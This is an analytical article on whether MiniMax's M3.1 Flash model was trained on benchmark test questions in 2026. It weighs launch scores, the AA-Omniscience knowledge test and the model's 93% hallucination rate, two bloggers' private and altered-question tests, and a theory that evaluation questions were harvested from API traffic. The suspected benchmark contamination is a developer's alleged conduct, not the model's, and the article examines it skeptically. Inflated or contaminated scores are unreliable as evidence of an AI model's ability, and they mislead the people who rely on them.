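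The DeepSWE result was probably the most striking for the price. It equalled the score Google had announced for Gemini 3.8 Flash in September and was less than two points below Meta's score for Muse Spark 1.3. Marie's objection to the September figures also applies here, because MiniMax did not run all the models in one controlled experiment. Riley (2026) pointed out in *MiniMax launches M3.1 Flash model* that nobody had independently checked MiniMax's DeepSWE result or DeepSeek's.

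AutomationBench has a similar problem. For Opus 5, MiniMax gave the score Meta had reported in September instead of Anthropic's own, much lower score. *Le nouveau modèle IA M3.1 Flash de la société chinoise MiniMax* ("The new AI model M3.1 Flash from the Chinese company MiniMax") repeats MiniMax's figure. MiniMax may have copied it from Meta or taken it from the same ranking. Anthropic's figure would have made M3.1 Flash's lead look much larger.

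### The independent score, the price and the speed

Artificial Analysis scored M3.1 Flash at 42 on launch day. Schock (2026), citing figures from The Decoder in *Preiskeller 🚪 Wer zahlt noch für KI?*, reports that this was 13 points higher than M3's score, at less than half the cost per task, and reportedly three points behind DeepSeek's model. Schock also mentions an obvious weakness, a hallucination rate of 93% on AA-Omniscience.

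This score is better evidence than MiniMax's table, because Artificial Analysis chose the tests and ran them the same way for every model. But like any score, it doesn't rule out memorisation.

MiniMax charges $0.15 per million input tokens and $0.60 per million output tokens, half of what it charged for M3. The price of cached input, which is text the model has already processed in an earlier request, is $0.015. It fell by more than 70%. In yuan, the comparison with DeepSeek looks like this:

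| Price per million tokens | Cached input | New input | Output |
|---|---|---|---|
| M3.1 Flash, at all hours | ¥0.10 | ¥1 | ¥4 |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash-1017, off-peak | ¥0.02 | ¥1 | ¥4 |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash-1017, peak | ¥0.04 | ¥2 | ¥8 |

Leiphone's *大肥鱼遇劲敌* ("The big fat fish meets its match") says MiniMax turned DeepSeek's off-peak price into an all-day price. That's true of new input and output, but MiniMax charges two and a half to five times as much as DeepSeek for cached input. Artificial Analysis averages prices by assuming seven cached input tokens and two new ones for each token of output. On that mix, M3.1 Flash costs ¥0.67 per million tokens, compared with ¥0.61 for DeepSeek's model off-peak and ¥1.23 at peak. The comparison gets worse for MiniMax as an agent rereads more of its earlier work, because that input is cached.

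MiniMax also announced that agent tasks would cost 70% less with M3.1 Flash than with M3. Artificial Analysis's later measurements roughly support this. On version 5.0.1 of the index, the average cost per task fell 62%, from $1.29 with M3 to $0.49 with M3.1 Flash.

MiniMax's speed claim is harder to reconcile with those measurements. The company advertised output at nearly three times M3's speed, with a median above 170 tokens per second, but M3.1 Flash took 17.1 minutes per task on the index, compared with 17.6 for M3. Artificial Analysis calculates this time by dividing the number of output tokens by the output speed. So either the speed-up was much smaller in these tests, or M3.1 Flash produced far more tokens per task, nearly three times as many if it ran three times as fast.

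Caixin's *MiniMax沉寂4个多月后再发新文本模型 大幅降价抢性价比市场* (2026) ("MiniMax releases a new text model after more than four months of silence") reported on 20 October that MiniMax's shares rose after the launch, then fell as low as HK$168.30, their lowest since the company listed. DeepSeek's release two days earlier may have contributed to the fall as much as M3.1 Flash did.

### Whether the climb was a record

Artificial Analysis tested M3.1 Flash and published a score on the day it came out, as it does for many models, so the model entered the Intelligence Index at the position its score gave it instead of climbing there over time. There is no good evidence that it climbed any ranking of benchmark scores at record speed.

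Space Bunny climbed the usage rankings. 智东西 reports that it was second on OpenCode within days and first on OpenRouter for a time. The reported 56.7 trillion tokens may well be a record for an anonymous model, but that total reflects the popularity of a free product and doesn't show whether the later benchmark scores were suspicious.

"Record speed" could also refer to the size of the gain from one version to the next. For MiniMax's own models, the gains on the Intelligence Index were as follows:

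| Change of model | Index in use | Earlier score | Later score | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| M2.5 to M2.7 | Before October 2026 | 34 | 38 | 4 |
| M2.7 to M3 | Before October 2026 | 38 | 44 | 6 |
| M3 to M3.1 Flash | Version 4, at launch | 29 | 42 | 13 |
| M3 to M3.1 Flash | Version 5.0.1 | 19 | 29 | 10 |
| M3.1 Flash to M4 | Versions 5.0.1 and 5.0.2 | 29 | 47 | 18 |

The first two rows come from an older Artificial Analysis page. The score for M4, which MiniMax released in December, comes from Artificial Analysis' *MiniMax-M4*. A point doesn't mean quite the same thing in every row, because the tests changed. Even so, 13 points was more than twice MiniMax's gain from either of its two previous updates, so people had some reason to be surprised.

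M4 then gained even more, in less than two months. This comparison is of limited use because M4 costs more than five times as much per token as M3.1 Flash, and people expect an expensive model to beat a cheap one. M3.1 Flash beat a model of the same size at half the price. M4 also comes from the company under suspicion, so its scores are weak evidence that M3.1 Flash wasn't benchmaxxed.

DeepSeek's updates are a better comparison. DeepSeek released *V4 Flash* as a preview in April and later trained the same model further. *DeepSeek Pushes the Frontier Again* reports that independent evaluators found a large jump in the model's ability to work as an agent. According to *deepseek v4 pro gets refreshed*, the August update of the larger V4 Pro also made large gains over its April preview, most clearly in coding. GLM-5.2's score on FrontierSWE more than doubled from one version to the next. Large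 gains from further training were therefore fairly common in 2026, and a 13-point gain does not by itself show that anything was wrong.

M3.1 Flash almost certainly improved on several of the index's tests. The index already combined nine tests in the summer, and if each counts equally, even a rise from 0% to 100% on one of them adds only about 11 points, though the actual weights may differ. If memorised questions explain most of the gain, MiniMax must have had questions from several tests in its training data.

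### Ordinary explanations for the rise

MiniMax's developer guide lists 428 billion parameters for the preview, the same as M3, so the simplest innocent explanation, a larger model, doesn't fit. The new model uses sparser attention, which should make it faster and cheaper to run but not more capable. However, MiniMax could have used the savings for more training or longer reasoning.

More reinforcement learning on agent tasks seems the most likely innocent cause. In this training, the developer gives the model a task, such as repairing a program, and lets it make many attempts. Software checks each result, and the developer then adjusts the model's parameters to make the steps in successful attempts more likely. A model can improve a lot this way without getting larger or learning many new facts. All six tests in MiniMax's launch table measure skills that such training builds, and so does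 much of the Intelligence Index.

For M3, MiniMax had already built a simulator that plays a software developer who clarifies requests, discusses solutions, objects to mistakes and switches between tasks. MiniMax used it in both training and evaluation, and said it aimed to get closer to real use than existing coding benchmarks do. M3.1 Flash may have had more of this training, but that is a guess. If it did, and if the practice tasks closely resembled the benchmarks, critics might call the result benchmaxxing even if the model never saw a test question.

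Longer reasoning could also have contributed. M3.1 Flash reasons before every answer, and developers can choose from five levels of effort. A model that uses more tokens on a problem can try more approaches and check its work, which often raises its score. M3.1 Flash is faster than its predecessor but takes about as long per task, so it must be generating more tokens, which is consistent with longer reasoning.

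MiniMax could also have trained M3.1 Flash on a stronger model's answers, though there is no direct evidence for this either. M3 had fallen well behind the leaders by September, so MiniMax had a lot to gain from copying their methods, and a company can usually close such a gap faster than it can build a lead of its own.

These explanations are much more convincing for the agent tests than for a sudden gain in factual knowledge, because practice at using tools doesn't teach a model many obscure facts.

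MiniMax could narrow the possibilities by describing how it trained the model, but its launch post doesn't mention the training data or practice tasks, or say whether MiniMax checked them for test questions. The only technical change it describes is the sparser attention. *Open-Weights Coding Leader* notes that MiniMax also released the earlier M2 without a technical report and did not disclose its training data or methods.

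## The jump in factual knowledge scores

Better training on agent tasks can't easily explain the gain on AA-Omniscience, Artificial Analysis's test of factual knowledge. M3 answered 16.7% of the questions correctly, and M3.1 Flash answered 56.2%. The hallucination rate also rose, from 18.4% to 92.8%. At least part of the gain may therefore come from attempting more questions rather than from benchmaxxing, since M3 often declined to answer and M3.1 Flash almost never did.

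### How AA-Omniscience works

*AA-Omniscience* (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, 2025) describes a set of 6,000 questions on 42 topics in six fields: business; health; law; software engineering; the humanities and social sciences; and science, engineering and mathematics. Every question is in English and has one short answer, such as a name, a date or a number. One question, which most people outside the relevant field couldn't answer, asks for the heating value of coal coke, a fuel, in million Btu per short ton to one decimal place.

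A program built around OpenAI's GPT-5 wrote the questions from official documentation and other published sources. It reworded or dropped ambiguous ones. It also removed questions about the source rather than the subject, such as one asking when the Python 3.13 documentation was last modified. Artificial Analysis tested the questions on models from many developers to make sure they were hard enough.

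Artificial Analysis published 600 of the questions and kept the other 5,400 private. The public questions cover the same mix of subjects, and models score about the same on them as on the full set. This was still true in October 2026, when *AA-Omniscience v1.1* compared 86 models on a revised version of the test and found an average difference of only 0.2 points between public and private questions. Developers in general don't seem to have gained much from having the 600 questions for nearly a year.

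If a model scored much higher on the public questions than on the private ones, that would suggest its developer had trained it on the public ones. Equal scores wouldn't rule out training on test questions, though, because the developer could somehow have collected the private questions and trained the model on those too.

During the test, the model has no search engine or other tools. The instructions ask for just the answer, and ask the model to be clear if it doesn't know, since "it is better that you say this than get the wrong answer". Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash then gives the reply one of four grades. For coal coke, the reference answer is 24.8:

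| Reply | Grade |
|---|---|
| 24.8 | Correct |
| 25 | Partially correct, because it is accurate but not precise enough |
| 28.0 | Incorrect |
| The model isn't certain of the value | Not attempted |

Let $c$, $p$, $i$ and $a$ be the numbers of correct, partially correct, incorrect and unattempted questions. Accuracy is the share of all questions that the model gets right:

$$\text{accuracy} = \frac{c}{c+p+i+a}$$

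The hallucination rate leaves out the correct answers. It is the share of the remaining questions on which the model gave a wrong answer instead of a partial answer or none:

$$\text{hallucination rate} = \frac{i}{p+i+a}$$

Artificial Analysis also publishes a net score, which adds a point for each correct answer and subtracts one for each incorrect answer:

$$\text{net score} = 100 \cdot \frac{c-i}{c+p+i+a}$$

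A model that declined every question would get a net score of zero. When the test came out in November 2025, that score would have ranked fourth out of 36 models, because nearly all the others gave more wrong answers than right ones.

Each model's score comes from a single run of 6,000 questions. At an accuracy of 56%, chance would typically shift the score by less than a point, so it can't explain a rise of 39.5 points.

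### The figures that drew suspicion

The rise in accuracy was one of the things that made Binkg suspicious, according to DoNews, which compares it with a more ordinary update. Kimi K3.1 Pro, which the Chinese company Moonshot released on 23 October, answered 51.0% of the questions correctly, up from 47.6% for Kimi K3. That gain of 3.4 points is less than a tenth of MiniMax's. The comparison makes MiniMax's gain look a little stranger than it was, because M3 could improve a lot just by answering more questions. Kimi K3 already got nearly half of them right, so it can't have been declining nearly as many as M3.

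An accuracy of 56.2% is also high in absolute terms. In spring 2026, Artificial Analysis listed GPT-5.5 first at 57% and Gemini 3 Pro Preview at 56%, so M3.1 Flash, a cheap model, had caught up with the best models of about half a year earlier.

The hallucination rate of 92.8% is easy to misread. It doesn't mean that 93% of the model's answers were wrong. If $A$ is the accuracy and $H$ the hallucination rate, the share of all questions that the model answered wrongly is

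$$\text{wrong} = H\,(1-A)$$

M3.1 Flash answered about 41 of every 100 questions wrongly (0.928 × 43.8%), and M3 about 15 (0.184 × 83.3%). Gemini 3.8 Flash was 1.6 points behind M3.1 Flash on accuracy, but its hallucination rate was 37.6 points lower, so it gave only about 25 wrong answers per 100 questions. The newsletter article *Independent AI testing authority turns from saturated knowledge benchmarks to harder business tests* gives an accuracy of 54% and a hallucination rate of 88% for an earlier test of Gemini 3 Pro Preview, or about 40 wrong answers per 100.

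| Per 100 questions | Right | Wrong | Partial or unanswered | Right, as a share of right and wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| M3 | 17 | 15 | 68 | 52% |
| M3.1 Flash | 56 | 41 | 3 | 58% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 55 | 25 | 20 | 69% |
| Gemini 3 Pro Preview | 54 | 40 | 6 | 57% |

M3.1 Flash and Gemini 3 Pro Preview have almost identical results, so the combination of high accuracy and a very high hallucination rate is not unusual. Such a model has a lot of factual knowledge and guesses when it lacks the answer. But the large difference between M3.1 Flash and its predecessor is odd.

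That difference looks much smaller in the last column. When M3 gave an answer, it was right 52% of the time, compared with 58% for M3.1 Flash. A reader who saw only those two numbers would probably think MiniMax had made a modest improvement.

### Whether M3 declined questions it could have answered

The innocent explanation is that M3 already had most of the knowledge and MiniMax changed only the model's willingness to answer. M3.1 Flash answered about 65 more questions per 100 than M3, counting only right and wrong answers, and got 39.5 more right. That is a success rate of about 61% on the extra answers:

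$$\frac{56.2-16.7}{96.8-32.0} = \frac{39.5}{64.8} \approx 61\%$$

This is higher than it should be if the only change were that the model declined fewer questions. A model that declines sensibly answers the questions it is most likely to get right, so it should do worse on the ones it skips. M3 was right on 52% of the questions it answered, so I would expect less than 52% on the ones it skipped, and probably a lot less.

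In June, Artificial Analysis published slightly different figures for M3, an accuracy of 15.0% and a hallucination rate of 16.1%. These also give a success rate of about 60% on the extra answers.

Answering more questions doesn't explain the whole gain. M3 got 52% of the questions it answered right. Even on the generous assumption that the ones it skipped were no harder for it, M3's accuracy across all questions would have been about 50% if it had answered as many as M3.1 Flash. M3.1 Flash scored about six points higher.

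Results from MiniMax's earlier models suggest that this assumption is too generous. M2.5, which is about half the size of M3, guessed heavily, and Artificial Analysis (2026) reported in February that its accuracy was only 25%. Its successor, M2.7, declined to answer more often. In March, Artificial Analysis (2026) reported that this change alone had cut the hallucination rate by 55 points to 34% and raised the net score from −40 to +1. These figures imply that M2.7 gave about 26 right answers and 25 wrong ones per 100 questions, compared with 25 right and about 66 wrong for M2.5.

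M2.7 gave about 40 fewer wrong answers per 100 questions without getting fewer right. It seems to have declined mostly questions it would have got wrong. If M3 did the same, guessing on those questions would have added few right answers.

But M3 probably declined too many questions. It was larger and newer than M2.7 and did better on most other tests, yet its accuracy on AA-Omniscience was about ten points lower. In June it attempted only 30.9% of the questions, fewer than any comparable model. The most likely reason for its lower accuracy is that it declined some questions it could have answered, which supports a weaker version of the innocent explanation.

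A reasonable guess is that M3 would have scored between 26% and 50% if it had answered every question. The lower figure assumes that it had no more factual knowledge than M2.7, and the higher one that it declined questions at random. That leaves 6 to 30 points of M3.1 Flash's accuracy to be explained by new knowledge, better recall or memorised test questions.

We can also ask how many questions MiniMax would have needed to explain the gap by memorisation alone. If $a$ now stands for the share that M3.1 Flash would have got right without any help, the earlier formula for memorised questions gives a memorised share $m$ of

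$$m = \frac{0.562-a}{1-a}$$

If $a$ is 26%, the model must have memorised 41% of the test, or about 2,450 of the 6,000 questions. If $a$ is 50%, the figure falls to 12%, or about 740 questions. Both exceed the 600 public questions, though the second does so only slightly. A large gap would therefore mean that MiniMax had obtained thousands of private questions, while a small one could come mostly from public questions, or from no test questions at all if M3.1 Flash knew a bit more than M3.

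### Why the totals can't settle it

The 61% is not a success rate that anyone measured. It comes from subtracting one model's totals from the other's, which quietly assumes that M3.1 Flash repeated M3's performance on the 32 questions per 100 that M3 had answered. It may instead have corrected many of M3's mistakes. These two invented cases give exactly the same total:

| Right answers by M3.1 Flash, per 100 questions | It repeats all of M3's mistakes | It corrects all of M3's mistakes |
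|---|---|---|
| On the 16.7 questions M3 got right | 16.7 | 16.7 |
| On the 15.3 questions M3 got wrong | 0 | 15.3 |
| On the 68 questions with partial or no answers from M3 | 39.5 | 24.2 |
| Total | 56.2 | 56.2 |

In the second case, M3.1 Flash got about 37% of the extra questions right. This is well below 52%, as one would expect from a model that has started to answer questions it finds harder. But it would also have learned the right answers to 15 questions that M3 got wrong, which would need a separate explanation. The truth probably lies between these cases.

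Artificial Analysis would need to compare the two models' answers question by question to see whether M3.1 Flash gained mostly on questions that M3 had declined to answer, and whether other models tend to get those questions right. A model usually learns the better-known facts about a subject first. If M3.1 Flash had done as well on the most obscure questions as on the easier ones, memorisation would be a more convincing explanation.

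Another check would be to give M3 the 600 public questions again and tell it to answer all of them. This would measure how many questions it could have answered correctly but declined. The margin of error would be about four points, so the test could easily distinguish an accuracy of 26% from one of 50%. A result near 50% would mean that most of the jump had an innocent explanation. A result near 26% would leave much of the jump unexplained, although it still wouldn't show that MiniMax had used test questions.

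### Size, base model and stored knowledge

A language model stores facts in its parameters, so a larger model can generally hold more facts. Jackson and colleagues found a clear association between size and accuracy among open-weight models. They found no such pattern for hallucination rates, which depend more on how a developer trains a model to handle uncertainty.

SemiAnalysis' *MiniMax M3.1 Flash Inference Benchmarks* lists the finished M3.1 Flash, like the preview, at the same size as M3. This suggests that MiniMax further trained M3 or its base model (the raw text predictor before post-training). But a company can also train a new model from scratch at the same size. MiniMax calls M3.1 Flash a "next-generation Flash model" in its launch post and doesn't say what it was built on.

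If the two models share a base, the rise in accuracy is harder to explain. A model learns most of its facts from the text in its first stage of training. Later training can make it attempt more answers and recall facts better, for example by reasoning for longer, but it usually doesn't add thousands of obscure facts. The innocent explanation would then depend heavily on how many facts M3 had learned but didn't give in its answers.

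A new base model, or a long period of further training on reference material, would make a genuine gain more plausible. The questions come from published documents, so a developer could raise its score without seeing any of them by training on more technical manuals, laws and textbooks. The model should then also answer correctly about facts that the test doesn't cover. For instance, a model that had learned the table containing the heating value of coal coke should also give the right values for other fuels, while one that had memorised the test question would give 24.8 for coal coke and perhaps get nothing else in the table right.

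More recent training data wouldn't help much, because Artificial Analysis estimated that the answers to fewer than 2% of the original questions first became public in 2025.

The comparison with Kimi K3 is more awkward for MiniMax. According to *Kimi K3 Redraws the Open Frontier, Muse Spark 1.1 Undercuts Competitors*, Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion parameters. That is more than six times as many as M3.1 Flash, yet M3.1 Flash scored 8.6 points higher on accuracy. Part of this lead could come from guessing, if Kimi K3 declines to answer more often. Size is also only a rough guide to factual knowledge, because developers keep getting more out of a given number of parameters. In November 2025 the highest accuracy was 39%, shared by Grok 4 and GPT-5, and Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience* (2025) suggested that Grok 4 might owe its position to its 3 trillion parameters. It is surprising, but not impossible,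 that M3.1 Flash reached 56% within a year at one-seventh of that size.

### What the jump did to the overall score

AA-Omniscience made up 15% of the Intelligence Index in version 4.3, the last before version 5. Artificial Analysis gave accuracy a weight of 10%, and gave 5% to what it calls non-hallucination, which is 100% minus the hallucination rate. M3.1 Flash gained on the first and lost nearly as much on the second:

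| Points contributed to the index | M3 | M3.1 Flash | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy, weighted at 10% | 1.67 | 5.62 | +3.95 |
| Non-hallucination, weighted at 5% | 4.08 | 0.36 | −3.72 |
| Total | 5.75 | 5.98 | +0.23 |

The most suspicious result therefore raised the overall score by only about 0.2 points. Nearly all of the 13-point gain over M3 came from the other tests. If memorisation accounted for the whole difference between 26% and 56% accuracy, removing it would lower M3.1 Flash's index score by about three points, from 42 to 39, which is still ten points ahead of M3.

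The calculation gives a weak reason to doubt that MiniMax was deliberately training for this part of the index. If M3.1 Flash had kept its new accuracy and M3's low hallucination rate, it would have scored almost 46, nearly four points higher than it did and slightly ahead of DeepSeek's V4.1 Flash-1017. MiniMax had already taught M2.7 to decline more often without losing right answers, so it presumably knew how to gain those points.

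However, training on test questions could also have caused the guessing. A model trained on thousands of questions that all come with an answer gets no practice at saying "I don't know". Honest training on factual questions can have the same effect if it rewards right answers and doesn't penalise wrong ones. Either could explain the high hallucination rate, so we can't infer from it which kind of training MiniMax used.

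## The tests behind the accusation, 19 to 27 October 2026

Two Chinese bloggers who test AI models did much to turn surprise at M3.1 Flash's scores into an accusation of benchmaxxing. Mao Laoban (猫老板, "Boss Cat") reported that the model solved nearly all of his old questions and almost none of his new ones. Binkg altered a published question, and the model answered the original version. The DoNews column describes both tests, but its source for Mao Laoban's verdict is a user who reposted it.

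### Mao Laoban's old and new questions

Mao Laoban runs a private ranking called Zhizhi (致知), which tests logic, mathematics and programming. A model may have to look for clues in a server's logs, find a route across a map under constraints, or work out the rules of a game that comes without instructions. He keeps the questions private and changes the set every month, but leaves some old questions in so that he can follow how models change.

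Each model gets three tries at a question, and the best one counts. A try needs valid reasoning as well as a correct answer to earn marks. According to the reposted verdict, M3.1 Flash scored close to full marks on the old questions and close to zero on the new ones.

The three tries make the low score more striking. If a model has a chance $p$ of solving a question on one try, and the tries are independent, its chance of solving it at least once in three is

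$$P = 1-(1-p)^3$$

With three independent tries per question, a model needs only a 63% chance per try to score 95%, while a score of 10% implies a chance of about 3.5%. A model tends to repeat its mistakes, so the tries aren't fully independent, but three tries still help a model that is just unreliable. If "close to zero" is accurate, M3.1 Flash could hardly do the new questions at all.

The check on reasoning matters for the old questions because a model that had memorised only the final answers would fail it. A developer who wanted to cheat on Zhizhi would therefore have to train the model on full worked solutions, which is more work, though a stronger model could write them cheaply.

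### What the Zhizhi result leaves out

DoNews doesn't give the number of questions, the exact scores or any other model's results on the same questions. The omission of other models' results matters most, because the new questions may have been harder. Someone who updates a test every month has good reason to make it harder, since a question that every model solves doesn't help rank them.

Some invented scores show how much depends on this:

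| Model | Old questions | New questions | Fall |
|---|---|---|---|
| M3.1 Flash | 95% | 5% | 90 points |
| A rival, if the new questions are much harder | 90% | 10% | 80 points |
| A rival, if the new questions are about as hard | 90% | 75% | 15 points |

M3.1 Flash's 80-point drop would be a serious problem if rivals fell by only 15 points, but it would need little explanation if they also fell by 80. Mao Laoban maintains a ranking, so he presumably has the rivals' scores and may well have looked at them before raising his doubts. His experience is a reason to take the result seriously, but readers can't check it.

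The number of new questions matters too. Private tests of this sort can be very small. SourcePulse's *llm_benchmark* describes one with similar rules that has just 30 questions, divided into 240 test cases, and also changes monthly. If Zhizhi is about that size, a month's new questions might number fewer than ten. The next table gives the chance that an honest model would solve none of them, depending on how often it normally solves questions of that difficulty:

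| New questions | Model normally solves half | Model normally solves a fifth |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 12.5% | 51% |
| 6 | 1.6% | 26% |
| 10 | 0.1% | 11% |
| 20 | Less than 0.1% | 1.2% |

A score of zero would be unremarkable on six hard questions but difficult to attribute to luck on twenty, even if those were also hard.

M3.1 Flash could also score zero for more mundane reasons. A new question might involve a type of task it wasn't trained on, such as working out the rules of an unfamiliar game. That would be a weakness, and perhaps a sign of narrow training, but it wouldn't mean that the model had memorised the old questions. The test software might also limit the length of replies. M3.1 Flash wrote very long replies on Zhizhi, and if a limit cut off its reasoning before it reached an answer, it would score zero however many tries it had. Reading a few of the failed replies would quickly show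 whether this happened.

### Hard questions solved in few tokens

Mao Laoban also observed that M3.1 Flash used more than 40,000 tokens per question on average but solved some of the hard questions in about 10,000. A model that reasons before it answers usually writes more on harder problems, so a short, correct solution to a hard one could mean that the model recognised the question and skipped most of the reasoning.

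This is weaker evidence than the gap between old and new questions, because such averages are misleading. Models often write the most when they are stuck, since they try one approach after another until they give up or reach the token limit. Suppose a model solves half the questions in 10,000 tokens each and fails the other half after 75,000 each. Its average is 42,500 tokens, so each question it solved took about a quarter of the average, even though it had memorised nothing.

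It's also unclear whether the average of 40,000 tokens covers one try or three, because DoNews gives it per question and each question gets three tries. If it covers all three, the average is about 13,000 per try, and a solution in 10,000 is quite ordinary.

Even 10,000 tokens is several thousand words, much more than a model needs to recite an answer. A response of that length could equally be a memorised worked solution or an efficient one that the model derived itself.

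To make the argument work, Mao Laoban would have to show that M3.1 Flash's short solutions were mainly to old questions, and that other models of similar ability needed far more tokens for those questions. DoNews reports neither finding. If the short solutions were spread evenly over everything the model got right, they would not strengthen the accusation.

### Binkg's altered question

Binkg used an altered-question test, which changes the condition that decides a known question's answer and checks whether the model's answer changes too. He took a question from the public part of AA-Omniscience about capacity planning, which manufacturers do at several levels. They use resource requirements planning (RRP) to work out whether they will need new factories in the years ahead. They use rough-cut capacity planning (RCCP) to check whether they have enough workers and machines over the coming months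 to carry out their master production schedule, the plan of what they will make and when.

The original question asks which long-term method forecasts needs such as the number, location and size of new plants. The answer is RRP. Binkg changed "long-term" to "medium-term" and replaced the new plants with the labour, equipment and capacity needed for the master production schedule, which makes the answer RCCP. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash-1017 and Google's Gemini 4 Argon answered RCCP, but M3.1 Flash still answered RRP.

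Shuzhi Benliu then put the altered question to M3.1 Flash, DeepSeek's model and Doubao, another Chinese AI assistant. In English, M3.1 Flash made the same mistake and the other two answered correctly. Shuzhi Benliu then translated the question into Chinese and asked each model again in a new conversation, and all three answered correctly.

| Tester | Language | M3.1 Flash | Other models |
|---|---|---|---|
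| Binkg | English | RRP (wrong) | DeepSeek V4.1 Flash-1017 and Gemini 4 Argon: RCCP |
| Shuzhi Benliu | English | RRP (wrong) | DeepSeek V4.1 Flash-1017 and Doubao: RCCP |
| Shuzhi Benliu | Chinese | RCCP (right) | DeepSeek V4.1 Flash-1017 and Doubao: RCCP |

The altered question was a fair test because its answer is a standard term that the other models found easily. Binkg changed two clues, the time span and the things being planned, so a model would have to overlook both to give the old answer.

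The other models' success doesn't show that the original question was missing from their training data, though. It had been public for almost a year, so any developer could have collected it. A model that has memorised a question can still answer an altered version correctly.

### Memorisation, confusion and chance

Memorisation fits the results well. A model that had memorised this question from AA-Omniscience would have learned its English wording. Binkg's version keeps most of that wording, which could trigger the original answer. A Chinese translation removes it, so the model would have to rely on its knowledge of the subject. The correct answer in Chinese suggests that this knowledge was sufficient.

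But the model may have memorised something other than the test question. Textbook definitions of RRP could well mention long-term planning and the number, location and size of new plants. A model that had read many of them might associate this style of question with RRP without ever having seen the test, and it would then make the same mistake as a model that had memorised the question.

It is also plausible that the model confused the two methods, which belong to the same planning system and have similar names. In the Chinese summary of the original, the question is about "resource requirements" (资源需求), which is most of the name of the wrong answer. If Binkg left the equivalent English words in place, they would make an error-prone model more likely to answer RRP. M3.1 Flash often gets facts wrong, as its many wrong guesses on AA-Omniscience show. The change of language is a little harder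 to explain this way, though a Chinese company's model may have learned the subject better from Chinese textbooks.

Chance could also explain the difference between the languages. Language models usually choose their words partly at random, so they can answer the same question differently on different tries. If M3.1 Flash had an even chance of answering RRP each time in either language, it would fail twice in English and then succeed in Chinese one time in eight. The difference depends on a single Chinese answer, and ten tries in each language would have been much more informative.

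Some rough numbers help in judging how much one wrong answer should change anyone's mind. The odds that the model had memorised the question, after it answers RRP, are

$$\text{new odds} = \text{old odds} \times \frac{P(\text{RRP} \mid \text{memorised})}{P(\text{RRP} \mid \text{not memorised})}$$

Suppose a model that had memorised the question would give the old, wrong answer 90% of the time, and one that hadn't would give it 20% of the time through confusion. Both figures are guesses. On these figures, seeing that answer multiplies the odds of memorisation by 4.5, so someone who had put the probability at 20% should raise it to about 53%, a substantial change that still leaves the question open.

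Shuzhi Benliu's English result makes bad luck a less likely explanation, but it does little to separate confusion from memorisation, because a model that confuses two terms will probably confuse them again when it gets the same words. The result therefore shouldn't multiply the odds by 4.5 again.

The number of questions Binkg tried also matters, and DoNews describes only one. If a model that wasn't benchmaxxed gives the old answer to 20% of altered questions, a tester who alters five questions has a 67% chance of getting the old answer at least once. There is no sign that Binkg discarded any results, but one example chosen by the accuser is weaker evidence than one from a list fixed in advance.

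An easy control would be to ask M3 the same altered question. If M3 also answered RRP, MiniMax could hardly have caused the mistake by training M3.1 Flash on questions collected from M3's API. If M3 answered RCCP, the suspicion would grow, because M3.1 Flash would have lost an ability that M3 had. Testers could be more thorough by altering several dozen public questions, mixing in altered questions that Artificial Analysis never used, and checking whether M3.1 Flash gave the old answer more often to the first group.

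### What a public question can prove

Binkg's question is one of the 600 public ones. Even if he had proved that M3.1 Flash memorised it, that would not show that any private questions had leaked. MiniMax could have downloaded the public set on purpose, or collected it by accident along with the rest of the web.

The public questions can't account for most of the rise in accuracy either, since memorising all 600 perfectly would have added only about five to seven points. MiniMax would also have needed many private questions, and Binkg has a theory about how it got them.

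### The theory about M3's API

Binkg suspects that MiniMax picked out the questions Artificial Analysis sent to M3's API in June and trained its next model on them. Several things would have to be true:

| What must have happened | Evidence |
|---|---|
| The questions reached computers that MiniMax ran | Likely, since Artificial Analysis used an API, but DoNews says only "if" MiniMax operated it |
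| MiniMax kept the text of the requests | None in public |
| MiniMax picked out the test questions | None in public, though the standard wording around them would make this easy |
| MiniMax obtained answers | None in public |
| MiniMax trained M3.1 Flash on the questions and answers | Binkg's altered question fits, but that question was already public |
| The training raised the score on private questions | The overall score rose, but M3 had also declined many questions that M3.1 Flash attempted |

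The steps in the theory aren't independent, so multiplying a probability for each one would make the theory look less likely than it is. A company that had decided to harvest test questions would make sure it stored them, found answers and used them in training. The theory therefore depends mainly on whether MiniMax made that decision, and there is no direct public evidence either way.

MiniMax would have had enough time to train on the questions. Artificial Analysis published M3's score on 8 June, and Space Bunny appeared 15 weeks later, on 23 September, according to 财经网's *MiniMax 最新模型 M3.1-Flash-Preview 上线* (2026) ("MiniMax's latest model, M3.1-Flash-Preview, goes live"). Six thousand short questions are very little text by the standards of model training, though MiniMax would probably have had to repeat them many times, since even Soofi S didn't learn all the GPQA answers in its training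 data.

In spring 2026 the best models could correctly answer about 57% of the AA-Omniscience questions without looking anything up. If MiniMax had got its answers by having one of those models respond from memory, and then trained M3.1 Flash on the responses, M3.1 Flash would have learned wrong answers to many of the remaining questions and repeated them confidently. Its results on AA-Omniscience are about what this would produce.

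That resemblance is weak evidence by itself, since Gemini 3 Pro Preview got almost the same totals. M3.1 Flash's roughly 2,400 wrong answers could reveal more. Artificial Analysis should have the text of each one, along with other models' replies to the same questions. Different models often make the same natural mistakes, but if M3.1 Flash gave the same wrong dates, names and numbers as one particular model far more often than other models do, that would suggest that MiniMax had trained it on that model's answers.

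Even then, MiniMax might have trained M3.1 Flash on a stronger model's answers to a broad range of factual questions, none of them from the test. Comparing the two models' mistakes on newly written questions would help check this. If they shared as many mistakes there as on AA-Omniscience, the cause would probably be general training on the stronger model's output. If the shared mistakes were concentrated in AA-Omniscience, that would be strong evidence that MiniMax had used the test questions.

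### Collecting questions without looking for them

In a simpler version of the theory, MiniMax kept a large share of all the requests sent to its API, had a stronger model answer them, and trained M3.1 Flash on the results. Test questions could have been included without anyone at the company knowing they came from Artificial Analysis or Mao Laoban, and the contamination would be careless instead of deliberate.

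There is no evidence that MiniMax did this either, but it would explain the Zhizhi result better than targeted harvesting does. MiniMax could recognise Artificial Analysis's requests by their standard wording. A private tester may send a few dozen questions with no standard wording, and it's difficult to see how MiniMax would have picked those out of its traffic, or why it would have tried to for a test that matters much less to its business.

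Mao Laoban's result is the only reported evidence that private questions may have reached MiniMax. If M3.1 Flash memorised his old questions, and he never published them, they must have leaked, and an API is the obvious route. Binkg's result doesn't imply a leak. However, the Zhizhi result also has the fewest published details.

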